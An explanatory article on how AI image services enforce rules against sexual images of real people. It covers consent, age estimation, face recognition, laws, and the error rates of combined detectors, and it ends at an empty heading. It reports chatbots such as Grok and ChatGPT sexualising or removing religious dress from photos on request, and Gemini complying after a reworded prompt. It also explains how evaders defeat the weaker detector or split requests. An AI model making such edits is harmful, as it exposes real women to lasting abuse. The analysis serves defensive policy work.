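# Content policies that forbid combinations of individually permitted requests

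## What is a rule against a combination?

Companies that run generative AI systems publish content policies that limit what people may make with them. Many of these limits cover a single thing wherever it appears, such as all nudity. Others apply only when two or more things are combined, and the main example is the sexual image of a real person. A policy may let an image model draw portraits of real people and pictures of naked adults, but forbid a naked picture of a real woman who never agreed to it. Such pictures are usually called nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means sexual or nude images of an identifiable person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent, including AI-generated images.

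A single product can offer both of the abilities that a rule forbids combining. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, gained an image generator in 2025 with a "spicy mode" for adult content. In late December of that year, Grok apparently began granting large numbers of requests to alter photos that other people had posted, Fortune (2026) reported. Musk said Grok should allow upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult humans", according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Grok could therefore undress invented people and edit photos of real ones, and the harm came from combining the two. In January 2026, xAI announced technical measures against editing pictures of real people in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).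 The acceptable use policy now on xAI's site, issued by SpaceXSI (2026) and effective August 14, prohibits users from altering a real person's likeness to show that person "in an intimate or sexual context".

An attribute is one property of a request or output that a rule can refer to, such as "shows a real person" or "shows nudity". A combination rule (or conjunctive rule) forbids two or more attributes together while permitting each alone. A blanket ban forbids one attribute in every context. With these two attributes, a combination rule forbids only images that show both a real person and nudity. A blanket ban on nudity also forbids images that show nudity without a real person, such as life drawings, anatomy plates and erotic pictures of invented people. Google and OpenAI, which IBTimes UK contrasts with xAI, have kept their systems away from explicit material in general, which is closer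 to a blanket ban.

### The formal statement

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, put the idea into symbols for TwoHamsters, their audit of image generators. Let $V = \{v_1, \ldots, v_n\}$ be a set of visual concepts, and let $G$ be a system that turns a request for those concepts into an image. Let $F$ be an ideal judge of safety, with $F(x) = 1$ when $x$ is safe and $F(x) = 0$ when it is unsafe. A harmful combination of harmless parts then satisfies

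$$F(v_i) = 1 \text{ for every } v_i \in V, \quad \text{and} \quad F(G(V)) = 0.$$

Most of the difficulty is in approximating $F$. "Ideal" here means that $F$ always agrees with the platform's policy and with human judgement, which no working filter does. A real safeguard tries to approximate $F$ from whatever information it receives.

Zhang and colleagues count an image $I$ as a violation only if it carries the unsafe meaning, $F_{\text{unsafe}}(I) = 1$, and shows all the concepts in the request, $F_{\text{align}}(I, V) = 1$. For a pair of concepts, the alignment term is the product of two yes-or-no values, so it equals 1 only if both concepts appear. This keeps a model from getting credit for safety because it failed to draw the second object. It also excludes images that are unsafe for some unrelated reason.

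A rule against a combination must specify how the parts relate to each other, as well as what they are. For example, a photograph of a fully dressed senator in front of a Renaissance nude contains both a real person and nudity. No sensible rule against sexual images of real people would forbid it, because the naked figure is not the senator.

*Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Nie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simpler definition, in which a combination is a logical conjunction of concepts, $m = c_1 \wedge c_2 \wedge \cdots \wedge c_k$, where $\wedge$ means "and". Its example is a child with wine, which yields an image of underage drinking. But the paper writes this combination as {Kids, Drink, Wine}, which includes the verb relating the child to the wine as a third part. Without the verb, the combination would also match a family dinner at which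 the parents have wine.

The same work groups combinations by theme. "Kids drink wine" and "boys drink beer" are different conjunctions with one theme, and a policy against underage drinking is meant to cover both, along with every other way of picturing it. Nie and colleagues point out that there is no well-established list of risky combinations, as there is for risky single concepts. This is probably because there are so many combinations to check. Fifty permitted attributes form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. Nearly all of these are harmless, and someone would have to find the few that are not. Zhang and colleagues show why triples matter with the example of a bent spoon, a lit candle and a tourniquet, household or medical objects that together make a scene of drug preparation.

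### Where the parts lie

Combinations also differ in where their parts appear, which determines what information a safeguard needs to detect them. Five forms cover most cases.

In the simplest case, a single image shows both of the attributes that the rule forbids together, such as a picture that puts a famous actor's face on a naked body. Leaving consent aside, everything the rule refers to is visible in the image, so a system that can recognise the actor and nudity has most of what it needs to apply the rule.

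Objects that are harmless separately can also suggest something harmful together. Syringes are common in vaccination leaflets and white powder is common in baking videos, but Zhang and colleagues found that the two in one frame suggest drug use. One detector (a classifier that decides whether one attribute is present) could identify the syringe and another the powder, both without error, and still not settle whether the frame shows drug use, since a pharmacist's bench might hold both. The answer depends on social conventions, which change over time.

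The parts may instead arrive through different channels, as when a user uploads a photo and types an edit instruction. The photo might be an ordinary holiday snapshot, and the instruction might ask for less clothing, which would be unremarkable if the upload were a fashion sketch. Neither input is a violation until the system applies the instruction to the photo. Models that answer questions about pictures also receive their input in two parts. *Safe Semantics, Unsafe Interpretations* (2025) paired everyday photos from public image collections with questions written so that the two together could imply something dangerous. To make sure that the words alone were innocent, the researchers had one language model answer each question without the picture and another check both the question and the answer for safety.

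A user may also spread the parts over several requests. One request produces a likeness of a real person and another an unrelated nude, and the forbidden image exists only once someone combines them, possibly outside the service. Splitting a forbidden task into parts that each look harmless is called decomposition. As it stands, the formal statement above does not cover this case, because $G(V)$ is a single output and Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume an attacker who gets one round with the system.

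Last, one part may be a fact outside the image, such as consent. Suppose two intimate photos online look alike in every relevant way, but the couple in one posted it themselves, while a hidden camera took the other. No one could tell from the images which was which. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) noted in its 2024 report on synthetic content that consent defines NCII and that an image does not normally reveal it. In the notation above, $F$ can no longer be a function of the image alone and has to be something like $F(I, k)$, where $k$ is what the people in the picture agreed to. The provider usually does not have $k$.

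Providers differ in how they handle the missing fact, which is whether the person depicted consented. OpenAI lets users of its video generator Sora upload images of people only after attesting that those people consent, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* (2026). The attestation comes from the uploader, who is the person with a reason to lie. The SpaceXSI policy leaves consent out of its clause on altering a real person's likeness. The clause makes no exception for people who agree, so it has only two parts, both visible in principle. On the same site, xAI's complaints page, *Reporting non-consensual intimate content*, keeps consent as a third part and covers sexual depictions of identifiable people "without their consent".

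Actual cases often mix the forms. The Grok edits combined an uploaded or posted photo with a typed instruction, and they were harmful because of a fact about the women in the photos that appeared in neither the photo nor the instruction.

### Where a provider can apply a rule

A commercial image generator is a chain of components. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the model, which generates the images, from the system around it, which contains most of the safety checks. A provider can act at several points in the chain and has different information at each.

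The earliest stage at which a developer can intervene is the training data. A developer can train classifiers on known abusive and explicit images, test them on large datasets, and use them to remove such material before the model learns from it. NIST describes this procedure and its limits. The makers of LAION-5B, a large public collection of images with captions, tried to remove sexual and harmful content, but some child sexual abuse material (CSAM, sexual imagery of children) remained. Better filters would reduce that, but they would do little to enforce a combination rule, because a model can learn a person's face from clothed photos and nudity from pictures of other people, then combine them in an image that resembles nothing in its training set. NIST calls this compositional generation. The model would keep this ability even if every nonconsensual image were removed from the data. To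 prevent it at this stage, a developer would have to remove one of the parts, such as all nudity, which would amount to a blanket ban on that part.

Next, a developer can train the model itself to decline certain requests, or alter an image model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, which is called concept erasure. In products where a language model passes the user's request to an image generator, the refusal can happen before any drawing starts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a public document on the product's safety measures, calls these "upstream refusals" and says they come from checks by a language model. The card for the earlier ChatGPT Images 2.0 says they come from safety classifiers.

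A prompt filter checks the request separately before generation, though in practice there is no sharp line between this and the refusals just described. The simplest version is a list of forbidden words. More elaborate ones grade a request by how sexually explicit it is, from a kiss upwards. NIST expects keyword lists to help less against NCII than against CSAM, again because of consent, since the same words can describe a picture that someone agreed to and one that she did not. A filter that receives only text also cannot identify the person in an uploaded photo. For this reason, OpenAI lists a combined analysis of the uploaded image and the prompt, in addition to its checks on each input, which it says targets malicious edits.

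An output filter checks the finished result before the user gets it, so it works on what the model drew, whatever the wording of the request. Unless the provider also supplies the image's history, the filter may be unable to determine whether a face came from a user's photo or was invented by the model. A joint classifier evaluates all parts of the request and output together. Zhang and colleagues write such a check as $S_M(p, I)$, a function of the prompt $p$ and the image $I$, while a text filter is $S_T(p)$ and an image filter is $S_I(I)$.

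Account-level review happens afterwards and covers more than one request, so it is well suited to finding combinations whose parts a user has spread out. For biological risks, OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse, and suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern of it. SpaceXSI also reserves the right to suspend or terminate accounts. Complaints arrive at this stage too. A woman who reports an image of herself through xAI's reporting channel supplies information that was not available to any filter, but by then the image exists and other people may have copies.

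### Measuring a safeguard

Two rates describe how well any of these checks works. Recall is the share of forbidden cases that the check catches, and the false positive rate is the share of permitted cases that it wrongly flags. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests, 20 of which break the rule, and its check flags 15 of those 20 and 49 of the 980 permitted requests. Recall is 15/20, or 75%, and the false positive rate is 49/980, or 5%. Of the 64 flagged requests, 49, or about three in four, were permitted. When violations are rare, most flags can be mistakes even if the false positive rate is low.

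To enforce a blanket ban on nudity, a filter only has to judge whether an image shows nudity. To enforce a rule against combining nudity with a real person, it must also judge whether the image shows a real person and whether that person is the one shown nude, so that it allows an image of a senator in front of a nude painting. If the rule also depends on consent, the filter must judge that too. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford University, told Business Insider, in an article about Grok's sexual settings, that a company without a hard line faces "a more complex problem with more gray areas".

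Overblocking, the refusal of harmless requests, can come from a detector's mistakes or from the rule itself. The false positive rate measures only the detector's mistakes. Under the simpler rule, a blanket ban on nudity, a filter that refuses an art student's request for a nude study of an imaginary model has made no error, because the rule forbids the picture. The filter could refuse every such request and still have a false positive rate of zero.

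## Which parts of the rule on nonconsensual intimate images can a system check?

A filter enforcing a rule against nonconsensual intimate images would have to determine whether a picture shows a real, identifiable person, whether it is intimate, and whether the person consented. Software can judge intimacy fairly well from the picture once someone has defined what counts as intimate. It can detect a lifelike face but often cannot tell whose face it is or whether it belongs to a real person, and it cannot detect consent.

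Recent laws define these parts in some detail. The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, to ban certain systems that generate such images. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). In England and Wales, the Sexual Offences Act 2003, which Parliament has amended several times for this purpose, covers both making and sharing the images.

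### A real and identifiable person

Famous people are the easiest to protect. A provider can keep a list of their names and check each prompt against it. OpenAI went further with Sora 2, the video generator it released in September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the product did not support making videos of public figures from text. Name lists are imperfect, since people share names and a prompt can describe a politician by office. But they cover most of the people a model can draw from a name alone, because a model usually needs many captioned pictures of a person in its training data to learn which face goes with the name.

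A private person is not on any such list. The model has probably never learned what she looks like, so a user usually has to upload a photo of her to reproduce her likeness. This helps with filtering, because detecting a lifelike face in a photo is much easier than identifying whose it is. At launch, OpenAI restricted uploads that featured a photorealistic person, a rule that can be applied without knowing who the person is.

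The shortcut of treating every lifelike face as real sometimes blocks edits to images of people who do not exist. When Guardian journalists asked Google's Gemini to edit an AI-generated portrait in 2026, it first refused, saying it could not remove clothing or head coverings from photos of "real people", according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026). Under a rule that protects only real people, that refusal was a false positive. Such errors may be acceptable, since the opposite error exposes an actual woman, but the law does not require these refusals. The research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch argued in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) that the EU ban should generally leave out depictions of people who do not exist, and the final text does leave out nude material that shows no identifiable person.

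A provider can sometimes check whether a face is synthetic if the image came from its own products. OpenAI attached signed metadata about origin to Sora videos, in an industry format called C2PA, and kept internal tools for recognising its own output. Such metadata is good evidence that a file came from a generator. Its absence does little to show that the file came from a camera, because many generators add no metadata and files often lose it when people copy them.

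The rule concerns images of real people, and even a perfect test for AI-generated images would not show whether the person depicted is real. A deepfake of a schoolteacher, for example, is AI-generated but depicts a real person. If someone uploads it and requests a more explicit version, a filter that allows synthetic images would let the abuse continue.

Legal definitions of an identifiable person also cover more than the face. Under the US act, a person is identifiable if her face, likeness or another distinguishing characteristic, such as a unique birthmark, appears in connection with the image. A former partner would recognise the birthmark in a picture cropped at the neck, but a face detector would find no face. The EU regulation covers realistic depictions of a person's face, voice or body, even if they do not fully match how she looks or sounds. Putting a real woman's face on an invented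 body therefore does not exempt the picture from the ban.

Some checks do require knowing whose face is in the photo. A provider might want to confirm that an uploaded portrait shows the account holder, or to block pictures of anyone who has objected. Face recognition does this with a neural network $f$ that turns each face into a list of numbers. Developers train the network so that two photos of one person give similar lists and photos of different people give dissimilar ones. The software then declares a match between faces $x$ and $y$ if

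$$\lVert f(x) - f(y) \rVert < \tau,$$

where the left side is the distance between the two lists and $\tau$ is a threshold that the provider chooses. With a low threshold the system misses some true matches, and with a high one it confuses people who look alike.

Privacy laws treat these lists of numbers as sensitive. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids companies from processing biometric data to identify someone, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. A photo counts as biometric data only once software processes it in a way that allows unique identification. In the US, the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get a written release before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry, and lets people sue over violations.

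With NCII, the provider would usually be scanning the face of someone who is not there to consent. Even if a provider kept a register of women who object to sexual images of themselves, and each woman explicitly consented to the scanning of her own face, the provider would have to scan everyone else's face too to find these women in new uploads. Most of those other people would never have heard of the register. The EU ban does not relax these rules. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, suggest that providers who run a platform could track and report misuse, but only in full compliance with privacy and data protection law.

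### An intimate depiction

All three laws cover full nudity and sexual acts, but they differ on pictures that show less. The US act uses the definition in an earlier federal statute, which lists sexually explicit conduct and the uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipple after puberty. The EU's list adds bare buttocks and bare female breasts, and its recitals exclude partial nudity that reveals none of the listed parts. The English definition also includes genitals, buttocks and breasts covered only by underwear or visible through wet or transparent clothing.

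An edit that shows a real woman standing in her underwear can therefore be an offence in England but fall outside the EU ban and the US act. The English wording, which refers to underwear and coverings of similar size, is less clear about swimwear. The difference between the laws matters in practice because the sexualised pictures of people that Grok produced in Reuters' tests did not show the full nudity that could fall under the US act.

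A list of body parts is convenient for a filter because a developer can train a detector on each part, set a confidence threshold, and test the result against labelled pictures. The EU text is harder to apply because it also depends on what an edit changed. An edit counts as manipulation if it increases the exposure of intimate parts, but not if it only brightens an existing nude or replaces its background. To distinguish these cases, a filter must compare the finished picture with the original.

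Lists of body parts also leave out clothing that matters greatly to the person wearing it. Julien Odoul, a French member of parliament from the far-right National Rally, posted an altered photo on X of a real Muslim woman with her hijab and long-sleeved dress removed, captioned "LIBERTÉ FRANÇAISE". It is unclear what software produced the picture. The Guardian's US operation then tested four chatbots and published the results on 1 October 2026. Young (2026) summarised the results in *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests*.

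The journalists used an AI-generated image of a woman in a hijab and asked each chatbot to remove the hijab. ChatGPT and Grok did so. Gemini refused, citing consent, but then removed it when asked to make her look more "western". Anthropic's Claude has no image-editing feature, and it replied that it would not make such an edit if it could. ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a Catholic nun's habit. Gemini did too, though it first declined to remove the turban.

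ChatGPT and Grok both declined to remove a dress from an AI-generated image of a woman. ChatGPT's explanation was that taking off a dress would expose the body, whereas a hijab is a head covering. Grok offered to "change the dress to underwear, a different outfit, or a partial reveal". The underwear version, which Grok presented as the milder alternative, could have fallen within the English definition if the woman had been real and had not agreed.

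In these tests, ChatGPT and Grok treated removing a dress as more serious than removing a hijab, though ChatGPT's later answer was that showing the hair of someone who wears a hijab can seriously violate her privacy or religious practice. The tests were a handful of requests about generated portraits, so they cannot establish how often the chatbots would make such edits, or whether they would treat a photo of a real woman the same way. A chatbot's explanations are also an unreliable guide to why it refused, because it generates them afterwards and may have no information about the filters involved.

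Eviane Leidig of the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a US think tank, told the Guardian that removing Muslim women's veils in images "may not be distinctly violative [of platform rules] but it's still harmful". Young reported that the centre had earlier analysed 1,326 posts of AI-generated imagery in India and found that sexualised depictions of Muslim women drew the most engagement, with 6.7 million interactions.

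A provider could add religious dress to its definition of intimacy, and a detector could learn to recognise when an edit removes a hijab. But the same edit is trivial for an actress who wore a hijab for a role, and the photo does not show whether the woman wears it out of belief. The definition would depend partly on her beliefs, so the filter would need another fact from outside the image.

### The age of the person shown

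Age determines which rule applies. An intimate image of an adult may be lawful if the person agreed, but consent does not make sexual imagery of a child permissible. A separate clause of the EU regulation bans systems that generate CSAM, and it does not mention consent. The US act also has a separate offence for images of minors (people under 18), which requires that the publisher intended to abuse or humiliate the child or to arouse someone.

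A provider rarely knows the birth date of the person in a photo, so it has to estimate their age from their appearance. This works well for small children and middle-aged people but badly for people close to 18, who look about the same just before and just after the birthday that changes their legal status.

Suppose an age estimator is right on average, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. It would put a ten-year-old at 18 or over about 0.4% of the time. It would do the same for someone who has just turned 17 about 37% of the time, and would put someone who has just turned 19 below 18 just as often.

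The usual remedy is a safety margin. If the service requires an estimated age of at least 25, only about 0.4% of 17-year-olds pass in this model, but about 95% of 20-year-olds and 5% of 30-year-olds fail. Raising the threshold lets fewer minors pass but rejects more adults, and no threshold removes the overlap.

OpenAI used a wide margin of this sort for Sora. Its classifiers looked for a "potential minor" in uploaded images and videos, and applied tighter limits to anything users made from those flagged. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes stricter moderation for pictures of "young-looking persons", which includes adults who look young. These adults lose some freedom to create, but the margin better protects teenagers whom the classifier would otherwise mistake for adults.

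An invented person has no true age to estimate, and whoever wrote the prompt may have labelled her an adult. EU law on child sexual abuse material covers people who appear to be children, so the judgement depends only on the picture. That test suits a filter better than a rule about actual age, although reasonable people will still disagree about whether some drawn or generated figures look 16 or 20.

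### Consent

A picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented, so a provider can ban all intimate images of real people regardless of consent, take the user's word, or ask the person depicted.

Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests for intimate images of real people, and in 100 of them the person depicted has agreed. A ban stops all 900 violations but also refuses the 100 users who have consent. If the service instead asks users to declare that they have consent, and 800 of the other 900 do so falsely, it stops only 100 violations, a recall of 11%, but refuses nobody who has consent. If it verifies consent, perhaps 60 of the 100 consenting people complete the procedure and 9 impostors get through, so recall is 99% but 40 permitted requests fail. These numbers are invented, and a real service's results would depend mostly on how many users lie and how many people are willing to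 be verified.

Sora 2 eventually had both a declaration and verification, although it used them for likenesses in general and not for intimate images specifically. At launch, it blocked videos of real people unless they had opted in through a feature called cameo, which OpenAI later renamed characters. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* describes a short, one-time video and audio recording that verified the user's identity and captured their likeness. The app asked users to read a string of numbers aloud and turn their heads in different directions, according to NDTV's *Explained*. These instructions presumably make it harder to enrol someone else with an old video, which is unlikely to show that person reading the same numbers.

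After enrolling, the user decided who could put her in videos, and she could revoke that permission. She could see every video that included her character, including other people's unpublished drafts, and could delete or report any of them. She could also turn on stricter settings that limited major changes to her appearance or kept her out of embarrassing situations.

This design also avoids much of the trouble with identification, because the provider can try to block every real face except those of people who enrolled, without having to recognise every private person. The biometric problem is smaller too, because the person who records herself is present and can agree to the processing.

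By March 2026, OpenAI had added the uploader's declaration for photos of friends and family, and it limited what users could create from these photos more tightly than it limited videos made with characters. The tighter limits were sensible because a declaration is weaker evidence than a recording made by the person herself.

A Sora-style check would probably not be enough for intimate images, because the EU regulation requires consent that is "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" for the particular generation or edit. A woman who lets friends put her likeness in comic videos has not agreed to appear in a nude one. A service for intimate images would have to show her what the requester wanted, or at least describe it closely, and record her answer. Under the EU recitals, systems intended for intimate images of real people should similarly have reliable ways to collect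 and demonstrate consent.

Some failures would remain even then. Congress defined consent as voluntary authorisation free from force, fraud, duress, misrepresentation or coercion. A camera can show that a live woman is reading numbers, but it cannot show whether her partner is standing behind the phone and threatening her. Under the US act, agreeing to the creation of an image or sending it to one other person does not establish consent to its publication. A generator has to accept or refuse a request before the file exists, so it cannot check what the user will do with it. If the woman later changes her mind, revoking access stops new videos but does not remove copies already saved elsewhere.

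OpenAI blocked sexual content whether or not it showed a real person, rather than relying on verified consent to permit nudity. It published separate results for the two categories. Its testers collected thousands of prompts meant to produce forbidden content, ran them through a version of the model without the usual restraints, and checked how the output filters handled the resulting videos. For adult nudity and sexual content without a real person's likeness, the filters caught 96.04% of forbidden videos and passed 96.20% of harmless ones. With a likeness, they caught 98.40% and passed 97.60%.

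About 1.6% of the forbidden videos with a real likeness got past the output filters, compared with about 4% of those without one. These rates are encouraging for the detection of nudity, but they cannot be evidence about the detection of consent, because the filters were meant to block nudity whether or not a video showed a real person's likeness. Testers also chose the prompts to be difficult, so the rates do not indicate how often ordinary users succeeded.

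OpenAI shut the Sora website and app on 26 April 2026, less than seven months after launch. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the end date for API access.

### What each law requires, and of whom

The three laws share the same core, but they apply it to different acts.

| | US (U.S. Congress) | European Union | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Identifiable by face, likeness or another distinguishing feature | Identifiable natural person | Another person whom the image shows or appears to show |
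| Realism of AI images | A reasonable person could not tell the whole from an authentic image | Credible face, voice or body, whatever the setting | Appears to be a photograph or film |
| Intimacy | Listed uncovered body parts or sexual conduct | Listed body parts, including bare buttocks, or sexual activity | Also includes parts that only underwear covers |
| Missing consent | To publication of an AI image | To that generation or edit | To the creation or sharing |
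| Forbidden act | Publishing | Supplying certain systems, or using a system for this purpose | Creating, requesting or sharing |
| Who must comply | Users who publish; platforms that host | Developers and professional users | Users |

Whether a picture is banned can depend on how the rule words its realism requirement. Under the EU recitals, the realism of the setting doesn't matter, so a photorealistic nude of a real actress standing on Mars falls within the ban. The US rule covers a picture only if a reasonable person viewing it as a whole could not distinguish it from an authentic one, and the Martian setting might well make this one distinguishable.

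English law puts the duty on the individual user. Under section 66E of the Sexual Offences Act, in force since February 2026, it is an offence to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of an adult without the adult's consent and without reasonably believing that the adult consents. Section 66F covers requesting such an image, and section 66B covers sharing one. The creation offence applies even if the picture never leaves the creator's computer. A provider's filter could not fully apply this test, because it includes what the user believed. These sections do not regulate the supply of image generators. In January 2026, ministers said they would create a separate offence of supplying nudification tools, and platforms have their own duties to deal with illegal images under the Online Safety Act 2023.

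The US act punishes publishing an image or threatening to publish it, but not making one. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a minor. For an AI image of an adult, a prosecutor must show that the person did not consent, that they had not voluntarily exposed what the image depicts in a public or commercial setting, that the matter is not of public concern, and that the publication either caused harm or was intended to. None of these facts is in the image, and some do not exist until after publication.

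Congress gave platforms a simpler task. The person depicted can send a signed request that identifies the image and states a good-faith belief that its publication was not consensual. The platform has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. A platform that removes an apparently unlawful image in good faith is not liable, even if the image later turns out to be lawful. This duty applies mainly to services that host user-generated content for the public. A standalone generator that returns a picture only to the person who requested it probably would not be covered.

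The EU ban is the only one of the three aimed mainly at developers. It covers a system whose purpose is to make nonconsensual intimate images. It also covers a general-purpose generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification and the developer lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Professional users, whom the AI Act calls deployers, break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material. The term excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities, so a teenager who digitally undresses a classmate in a photo at home would fall under national criminal law instead.

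A developer can comply with the EU ban without determining consent in every case. Regulators will examine the safeguards as a whole, such as cleaned training data, refusal training, prompt and output filters, and complaint handling. Under the recitals, such measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden images or make them sufficiently unlikely. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). How much protection is sufficient is still partly open. The European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026).

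## What happens to errors when two detectors must agree?

A developer covered by the EU ban needs safeguards that make the forbidden images sufficiently unlikely. The most direct way to enforce a rule against sexual images of real people is to run two detectors, one for nudity and one for real people, and block a request only if both fire. This makes false alarms rarer, but it lets more forbidden requests through than either detector would alone.

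Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the recall of the two detectors on forbidden requests. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be their false positive rates, meaning the share of requests without the attribute that each one flags anyway. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that among requests of the same kind, knowing whether one detector fired does not help to predict whether the other did. The filter then catches a forbidden request with probability

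$$r = r_1 \times r_2,$$

and it wrongly blocks a request that has neither attribute with probability $f_1 \times f_2$.

Permitted requests with only one of the attributes fall in between. The filter blocks a nude of an invented person if the nudity detector fires correctly and the real-person detector fires wrongly, which has probability $r_1 \times f_2$. For a clothed picture of a real person, the probability is $f_1 \times r_2$. Since a good nudity detector has an $r_1$ close to 1, the filter refuses permitted nudes about as often as the real-person detector gives a false alarm.

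Doctors use the same rule when they diagnose a disease only if two tests are both positive. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* notes that this is sometimes called "believe the negative", because one negative result overrides a positive one. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, found that the rule works best for rare conditions, where most errors would otherwise be false positives. The comparison is imperfect because both medical tests look for the same disease, while the filter's detectors look for different things.

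Without independence, the product may be wrong, but joint recall still has limits. The filter cannot catch more than the weaker detector catches. At worst, the two detectors never miss the same request, so their misses add up to $(1 - r_1) + (1 - r_2)$. Therefore

$$\max(0,\; r_1 + r_2 - 1) \;\le\; r \;\le\; \min(r_1, r_2).$$

These limits are a case of the Boole–Fréchet inequalities. Böttcher and colleagues note that no tighter limits are possible if one knows only how each test performs separately.

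### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 20,000 are sexual, 100,000 show a real person and 1,000 have both attributes. For simplicity, "sexual" and "nude" mean the same thing, and all 1,000 requests with both attributes are forbidden. The nudity detector has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. The real-person detector, whose task is harder, has a recall of 85% and a false positive rate of 5%. The two detectors' errors are independent.

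| Kind of request | Number | Chance that both detectors fire | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual, real person | 1,000 | 0.95 × 0.85 = 80.75% | 807.5 |
| Sexual, no real person | 19,000 | 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% | 902.5 |
| Real person, not sexual | 99,000 | 0.01 × 0.85 = 0.85% | 841.5 |
| Neither | 881,000 | 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05% | 440.5 |

The filter misses about 193 of the 1,000 forbidden requests (1,000 − 807.5) and blocks about 2,185 harmless ones (902.5 + 841.5 + 440.5). Four in five of the blocked harmless requests have one of the two attributes, even though 88% of all requests have neither.

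A blanket ban on sexual content needs only the nudity detector. It catches 950 of the 1,000 forbidden requests and misses 50. It also blocks 18,050 of the 19,000 sexual requests that don't involve a real person (95%) and 9,800 of the 980,000 requests that are not sexual (1%), for a total of 27,850 harmless requests. Only the 9,800 are detector errors, since the ban is meant to cover the other 18,050.

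The ban stops about 143 more forbidden requests than the combination rule but refuses about 25,700 more harmless ones, or roughly 180 for each additional violation stopped. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad each kind of error is. Refusing a life drawing is a nuisance to the person who asked, but a sexual image of a real woman can harm her for years.

The provider can also run the detectors one after the other and skip the second whenever the first finds nothing. Böttcher and colleagues show that this changes the number of tests but not the accuracy. If the nudity detector goes first, it flags 19,000 + 9,800 = 28,800 requests, and only these need the second check. If the real-person detector goes first, 130,000 do. Checking for nudity first therefore requires fewer tests, and if the second check uses face recognition, far fewer faces are scanned.

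### The weaker detector and the person trying to evade it

Even with a perfect nudity detector, the example's filter would have a recall of 85%, because the real-person detector would still miss 15% of the forbidden requests. For two equally good, independent detectors to reach a joint recall of 95%, each needs a recall of $\sqrt{0.95}$, or about 97.5%. Three such detectors would need about 98.3% each. Each detector's allowed miss rate is roughly the 5% that the provider is willing to accept, divided by the number of detectors.

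Real detectors can fall well short of this. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) tested a nudity detector on images chosen because the nudity was easy to recognise. The detector's overall accuracy was only 68% to 73.33%, with both misses and false alarms. These figures measure accuracy rather than recall, but if one detector's recall were 70%, a combination rule would catch at most 70% of forbidden images, however well the other detector worked.

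A real-person detector that recognises only celebrities will miss requests about other real people. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan. They needed to know which of these showed celebrities. A classifier trained on a fixed set of identities was right for 68% of 100 hand-labelled images, and a system built on Google's Gemini was right for 88%. The Gemini system classified 55.8% of the full collection as showing people who were not celebrities. If a provider received requests with the same mix of targets, a real-person detector that recognised every celebrity but nobody else could catch at most about 44% of them.

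Someone can evade the combination rule by defeating either the nudity detector or the real-person detector. Evading a blanket ban on nudity requires defeating the nudity detector, so the combination rule can never be harder to evade than a ban that uses the same nudity detector. If an evader halves the real-person detector's recall, to 42.5%, joint recall falls to about 40%, and no improvement to the nudity detector can raise it above 42.5%.

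Repeated attempts widen the gap. If each attempt had an independent chance of getting past the filter, someone who tried five times would have about a 66% chance of succeeding at least once under the example's combination rule, compared with 23% under the ban. The real figures would probably be lower, since a detector that recognises a photo once is likely to recognise it again.

### Lower thresholds

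Lowering the real-person detector's threshold catches more real people but also flags more invented ones. The table shows how this could affect the example if the nudity detector stayed the same. The recall and false positive rates are again invented.

| Real-person detector's recall | Its false positive rate | Forbidden requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 5% | 193 | 2,185 |
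| 95% | 20% | 98 | 6,313 |
| 99% | 50% | 60 | 14,410 |
| 100% | 100% | 50 | 27,850 |

In the last row, the detector flags every request as showing a real person, so the results are the same as under the blanket ban. A combination rule therefore gradually becomes a blanket ban as the provider becomes less willing to risk missing a real person. A provider that treats every lifelike face as real is already partway there.

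### A part that no detector can see

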